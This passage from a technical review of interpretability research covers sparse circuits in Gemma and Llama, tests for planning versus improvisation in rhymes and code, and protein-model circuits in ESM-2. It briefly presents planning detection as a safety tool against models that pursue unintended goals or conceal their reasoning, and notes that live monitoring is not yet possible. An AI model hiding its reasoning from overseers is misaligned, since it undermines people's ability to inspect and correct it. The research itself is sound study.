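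The team also trained ten masks with different sparsity multipliers. The latents in the smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in the larger ones, so the core of a circuit doesn't depend much on the size researchers ask for. A different set of latents might still work just as well. The team could have looked for one by training masks of the same size from different random starting points or on different prompts.

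### Neurons instead of latents

In the comments, Marks had also suggested repeating the comparison on neurons. The authors wanted to, but said their method would have to use the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which aren't comparable with whole attention heads or MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE latents on subject-verb agreement, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size to Gemma 2 9B.

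Researchers had underestimated neurons in earlier comparisons because they measured the MLP's output, where the layer has already mixed its neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, circuits of the same quality were about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons.

A newer scoring method called RelP closed the gap. It calculates the gradient as if the model's nonlinear steps were linear, with attention weights and similar quantities fixed at their values for the given prompt. It needs one backward pass, while the team's version of integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The team's additional tests on Gemma 2 9B supported the same conclusions, even though the team allowed error nodes into the SAE circuits,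 which should have helped the SAEs.

These results weaken the case for using SAEs to find small circuits, since neurons need no extra training and leave nothing unexplained in an error node. They provide less evidence about learned masks. Arora and colleagues found that RelP was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests for circuit-finding methods, which suggests that integrated gradients is no longer the strongest baseline for masks. But RelP brought no improvement for SAEs on the residual stream, the kind the Gemma team used. The advantage of masks over gradient-based scores may therefore hold for those SAEs even if it disappears for neurons.

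## Using a circuit to predict errors, detect planning and study proteins

A circuit that scores well shows which parts of a model are enough to perform a task. Nainani and his co-authors have also used circuits to predict when a model will make a mistake, test whether it plans ahead, and identify the evidence it relies on.

### A mistake that the circuit predicts

A Python dictionary stores key-value pairs, and a program can look up only the keys. In the dictionary-key task, Gemma 2 9B should therefore predict the "Traceback" error whenever the name in the lookup isn't a key.

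Caples and colleagues found that their circuit for this task relies heavily on latents that detect duplicated tokens. If the name in the lookup has appeared before, these latents become active and Gemma outputs a value. If it hasn't, Gemma outputs "Traceback". But the latents respond to any repeated token, whether or not it is a key, so Gemma should miss the error when the name appears only as a value. To test this, the team swapped the keys and values:

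```
age = {"Isabella": 19, "Emma": 18, "Tom": 17, "Ethan": 18, "Ava": 12}
age = {19: "Isabella", 11: "Emma", 17: "Tom", 18: "Ethan", 12: "Ava"}
```

Both prompts then look up `age["Ethan"]`. The first dictionary returns 18, and the second causes an error.

| Next token | Probability, names as keys | Probability, names as values |
|---|---|---|
| `1` | 95.00% (correct) | 66.12% |
| `'` | below 0.28% | 10.29% |
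| `>>>` | 2.56% | 8.96% |
| `Traceback` | below 0.28% | 7.80% (correct) |

This example shows that Gemma can fail this way. It is also evidence for the circuit, because the team designed the prompt from what they had learned about the latents. But the post includes only one such prompt, so we can't tell from it how often Gemma makes the mistake.

The cause is also uncertain. Gemma might treat a dictionary as a list of name–number pairs and ignore their order, which would also produce 18 for Ethan. Every number in both dictionaries starts with 1, and Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so we can't tell from its output whether it found Ethan's number. The post doesn't report switching off the duplicate latents on the second prompt, which would test the cause directly. If those latents cause the mistake, the probability of "Traceback" should rise.

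Duplicate detection can't be the whole explanation. "Ethan" repeats in both prompts, yet swapping the keys and values raised the probability of "Traceback" from below 0.28% to 7.80%, so some other part of Gemma must respond to the swap.

### Two criteria for planning

Language models write one token at a time, but they may choose a later word in advance and then write the words before it to fit. Earlier in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Internal units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" units, the line ended in "powerful habit" instead, and the words before it changed too.

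In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (August 2025), Nainani and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into a general test. Part of their motive was safety, since hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. They count a latent as planning for a later token if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** Each latent has a fixed direction that it adds to the model's activations. Multiplying this direction by the model's output matrix shows which tokens it promotes. The later token must be among the top few (the top ten in the paper's examples).
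- **Precursor influence:** The researchers subtract a multiple of that direction at an earlier position and let the model continue writing. The next token must change, at least one token between it and the later token must change, and the later token must disappear.

If a latent promotes the later token but affects the output only just before that token, they call it improvisation.

Testing every latent at every position would take too long. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, with about 16,000 latents per layer, so a prompt of 100 tokens would need 26 × 16,000 × 100 tests, or about 42 million. (The paper gives 4.2 million, which is a slip.) The team therefore narrowed the search with circuits. On the couplet, the procedure works like this:

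1. For each token in the second line, find a circuit that recovers at least 60% of the model's original prediction.
2. Keep the latents in that circuit that promote a later word, such as "habit". Group those that promote the same word from the same layer and position.
3. Suppress each group at several strengths and check for precursor influence.
4. If a group passes, work backward to find the earliest position where suppressing it still removes the word.
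5. Check whether the remaining latents affect "habit" when it is the very next token, which would indicate improvisation.

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of the circuits for the earlier words contained latents that met both criteria. In the circuit for "habit", some latents responded to sounds such as "/et/" and others to words that express compulsion, such as "must". The latents that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step. The team concluded that Gemma had improvised the rhyme.

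That conclusion applies to one prompt and only to the SAEs on MLP outputs. The first criterion also tests for a particular word, so it would miss a plan for a rhyming sound.

### Why the planning circuits are so large

These circuits have 20,000 to 30,000 latents each, far more than the ones in Gemma 2 9B, probably in large part because of zero ablation. No averages over a template supplied the shared context, so each circuit had to include everything that represents the text as Python or verse, as well as what determines the next token.

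Zero ablation has no effect on a latent that is already at zero, so it is better to compare a circuit's size with the number of active latents than with the total. According to the paper, each SAE has 32 active latents per token, or 832 across the 26 layers. A 100-token prompt would have about 83,000, and a circuit of 20,000 to 30,000 would contain about a quarter to a third of them. The couplet is so short that its circuit of about 26,000 latents may include nearly every active one. Circuits this large are useful for narrowing a search, but they are too large for a person to read as an explanation.

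### Planning in code

The team then ran the pipeline on 60 tasks from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of short Python tasks. The instruction-tuned model solves all 60. The team labelled 24 of them as planning or improvisation and also gave those 24 to the base model, which has no instruction tuning.

| Label for the instruction-tuned model | Tasks | Solved by the instruction-tuned model | Solved by the base model |
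|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Improvisation | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The clearest case of planning comes from a task that requires sorting pairs by their second item, for which the model writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Before the model writes the comma, a latent at "sorted" already promotes the "1" that comes near the end. When the team suppressed "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second item. The comma is useful only if something follows it, so this effect is consistent with planning.

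Another of the paper's main examples is much weaker. Asked to "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", the model writes the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The paper traces the plan for the "2" back to the word "find". But a transformer's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. At "find", the model has not yet received "tetrahedral", so the activations there can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppression still turned the program into an incorrect recursive one. A latent can therefore meet both criteria without representing a plan.

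The team classed some predictions as "can't say" and excluded them from its figures. In one, the later token was "for", which already appeared in the prompt, so a latent promoting it might only reflect the earlier text. In another, suppressing a minus sign made the model output a long run of quotation marks, so the later token may have disappeared only because the intervention broke the model. Of the 60 tasks, 36 ended up with neither label.

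The base model failed only on the planning tasks, a pattern that would rarely arise by chance. On the tetrahedral task, its latents promoted both the "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does. However, the planning tasks may just be harder. The team also chose only tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves, which guaranteed its perfect score.

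The main practical limit for safety use is that the pipeline can't yet monitor a model during generation, because it needs the finished output to identify which later tokens to look for. The team suggests that a live version could look for latents that promote tokens absent from the prompt.

### Whether planning depends on size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, defines planning more strictly. Under its definition, a plan must cause the later word and also lead the model to write preceding words that suit it. Precursor influence requires only that the words in between change.

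They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In one task, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off its latents for the planned word made "an" less likely. Boosting such latents where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the four- and eight-billion-parameter models, so these models seem to have part of the planning mechanism.

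Couplets gave a different result. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the latents for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before it also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme any more likely. The models had information about the rhyme in advance, but there was little sign that they used it to choose words that would lead to the rhyme.

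This agrees with Nainani's couplet result, but it also shows how his criteria could produce both false positives and false negatives. The precursor influence criterion could wrongly count the changed words as evidence of planning. The future-token encoding criterion could miss the rhyme because Qwen-3 represents its vowel and final consonant with separate latents.

A later experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B avoids the second problem by using no latents. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced the residual stream at a line break, at every layer, with the stream from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The next line used the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference small enough to be chance. If Gemma 2 2B plans its rhymes, the plan doesn't seem to pass through the line break, where Lindsey's team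 found one in Claude.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) disagree that small models improvise. In *What's the plan?*, they steered 23 models, including some from the Gemma 2 family, and concluded that planning is universal from one billion parameters upward. They added a vector for a different rhyme at either the line break or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. Success at the last word is weak evidence of planning, because a model that attends to that word only when producing the rhyme would be affected the same way.

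For their better evidence, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have favoured it. Nainani tested only one couplet, which isn't enough to rule out this weaker kind of planning in Gemma.

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans its rhymes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Only Gemma 3 27B used that information. Replacing its activations at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of lines, while the other models relied on the last word of the first line.

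### What a protein model relies on

Nainani's master's thesis applies circuit methods to ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. Researchers can use its internal calculations to predict contacts, the pairs of amino acids that are close together in the folded protein. Nainani and colleagues studied two proteins for which unmasking a few amino acids suddenly improves the prediction. They measured contact recovery, which is the total predicted probability of contact between two distant segments divided by the same total when the model receives the full sequence.

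| Protein | Extra amino acids revealed | Contact recovery before and after | Latent–position pairs in the circuit | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, a bacterial enzyme | 2 | 0.02, 0.58 | 2,401 | 0.022% |
| TOP2, a yeast enzyme | 4 | 0.06, 0.86 | 1,801 | 0.015% |

The team used SAEs at every fourth layer, eight in total. They replaced latents' activations with those from the more heavily masked sequence and looked for the smallest set of latents that could keep 70% of the improved score. As in the planning project, most latents are inactive on any one input. Each SAE has 64 active latents at each position, and the circuits contain roughly 1% of the active latents. That is still a far smaller share than in the planning circuits, probably in part because the replacement activations come from an almost identical sequence, so the circuit needs to contain only what differs between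 the two.

Thousands of pairs are too many to examine one by one, so the team also found the smallest sufficient set at each of several layers, without changing the other layers. These sets had 11 to 50 pairs. At layer 4, many latents detect motifs, which are short patterns in the sequence. One is active two positions before the amino acid isoleucine, and in MetXA it became active only when the team revealed the isoleucine at position 133. At layers 8 to 16, some latents detect domains, which are larger sections that recur across many proteins and have a typical structure or function.

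The team proposed that the motif detectors gate the domain detectors. To test this, they set a motif latent to its value from the masked sequence and recorded how a domain latent changed. They then applied only the domain latent's change in a fresh run and measured contact recovery. Most domain detectors had at least one motif detector among their strongest inputs. This supports a causal link from motifs to domains, but the test only measures how much one latent influences another. It doesn't establish gating, which would require a domain detector to stay off when its motifs are missing.

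To check the domain labels, the team used a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen protein with the domain activates the latent more strongly than one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. According to the abstract, 18 of 23 proposed domain detectors scored at least 0.95. (The main text counts 17, but it names only five with lower scores, which fits 18.)

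A high AUROC shows that a latent is a good indicator of a domain, but not why the latent helps predict contacts. In MetXA, detectors for the protein's own domains mattered less than detectors for domains it isn't known to have. At layer 8, removing the detectors for its own domains eliminated 9.5% of the recovery that the latents had to explain, while removing the others eliminated 38%. The team suggests that the model cross-checks related folds. These latents may instead respond to some feature that several domains share, in which case their labels are misleading.

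The error nodes make the explanation less complete. In MetXA at layer 8, the error node alone gives a contact recovery of 0.255, and a sufficient circuit needs 0.40. The latents therefore only have to account for the remaining 0.145, and the percentages above refer to that remainder. Many latents also have no label, including 42 of the 50 pairs at layer 12 in MetXA.

The study does not seem to have appeared in a journal. Nainani's CV lists it as a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper and as under review at *PNAS*, while the lab's website still lists it as an August 2025 preprint.

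The team had suggested extending the work with cross-layer transcoders, which learn latents jointly across layers. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) has since applied them to ESM-2 on different tasks, classifying protein families and predicting function. Its circuits use well under 1% of the latents and retain up to 79% of the model's accuracy. The researchers also used the circuits to steer the design of new protein sequences, which beat other methods in more than 70% of cases.
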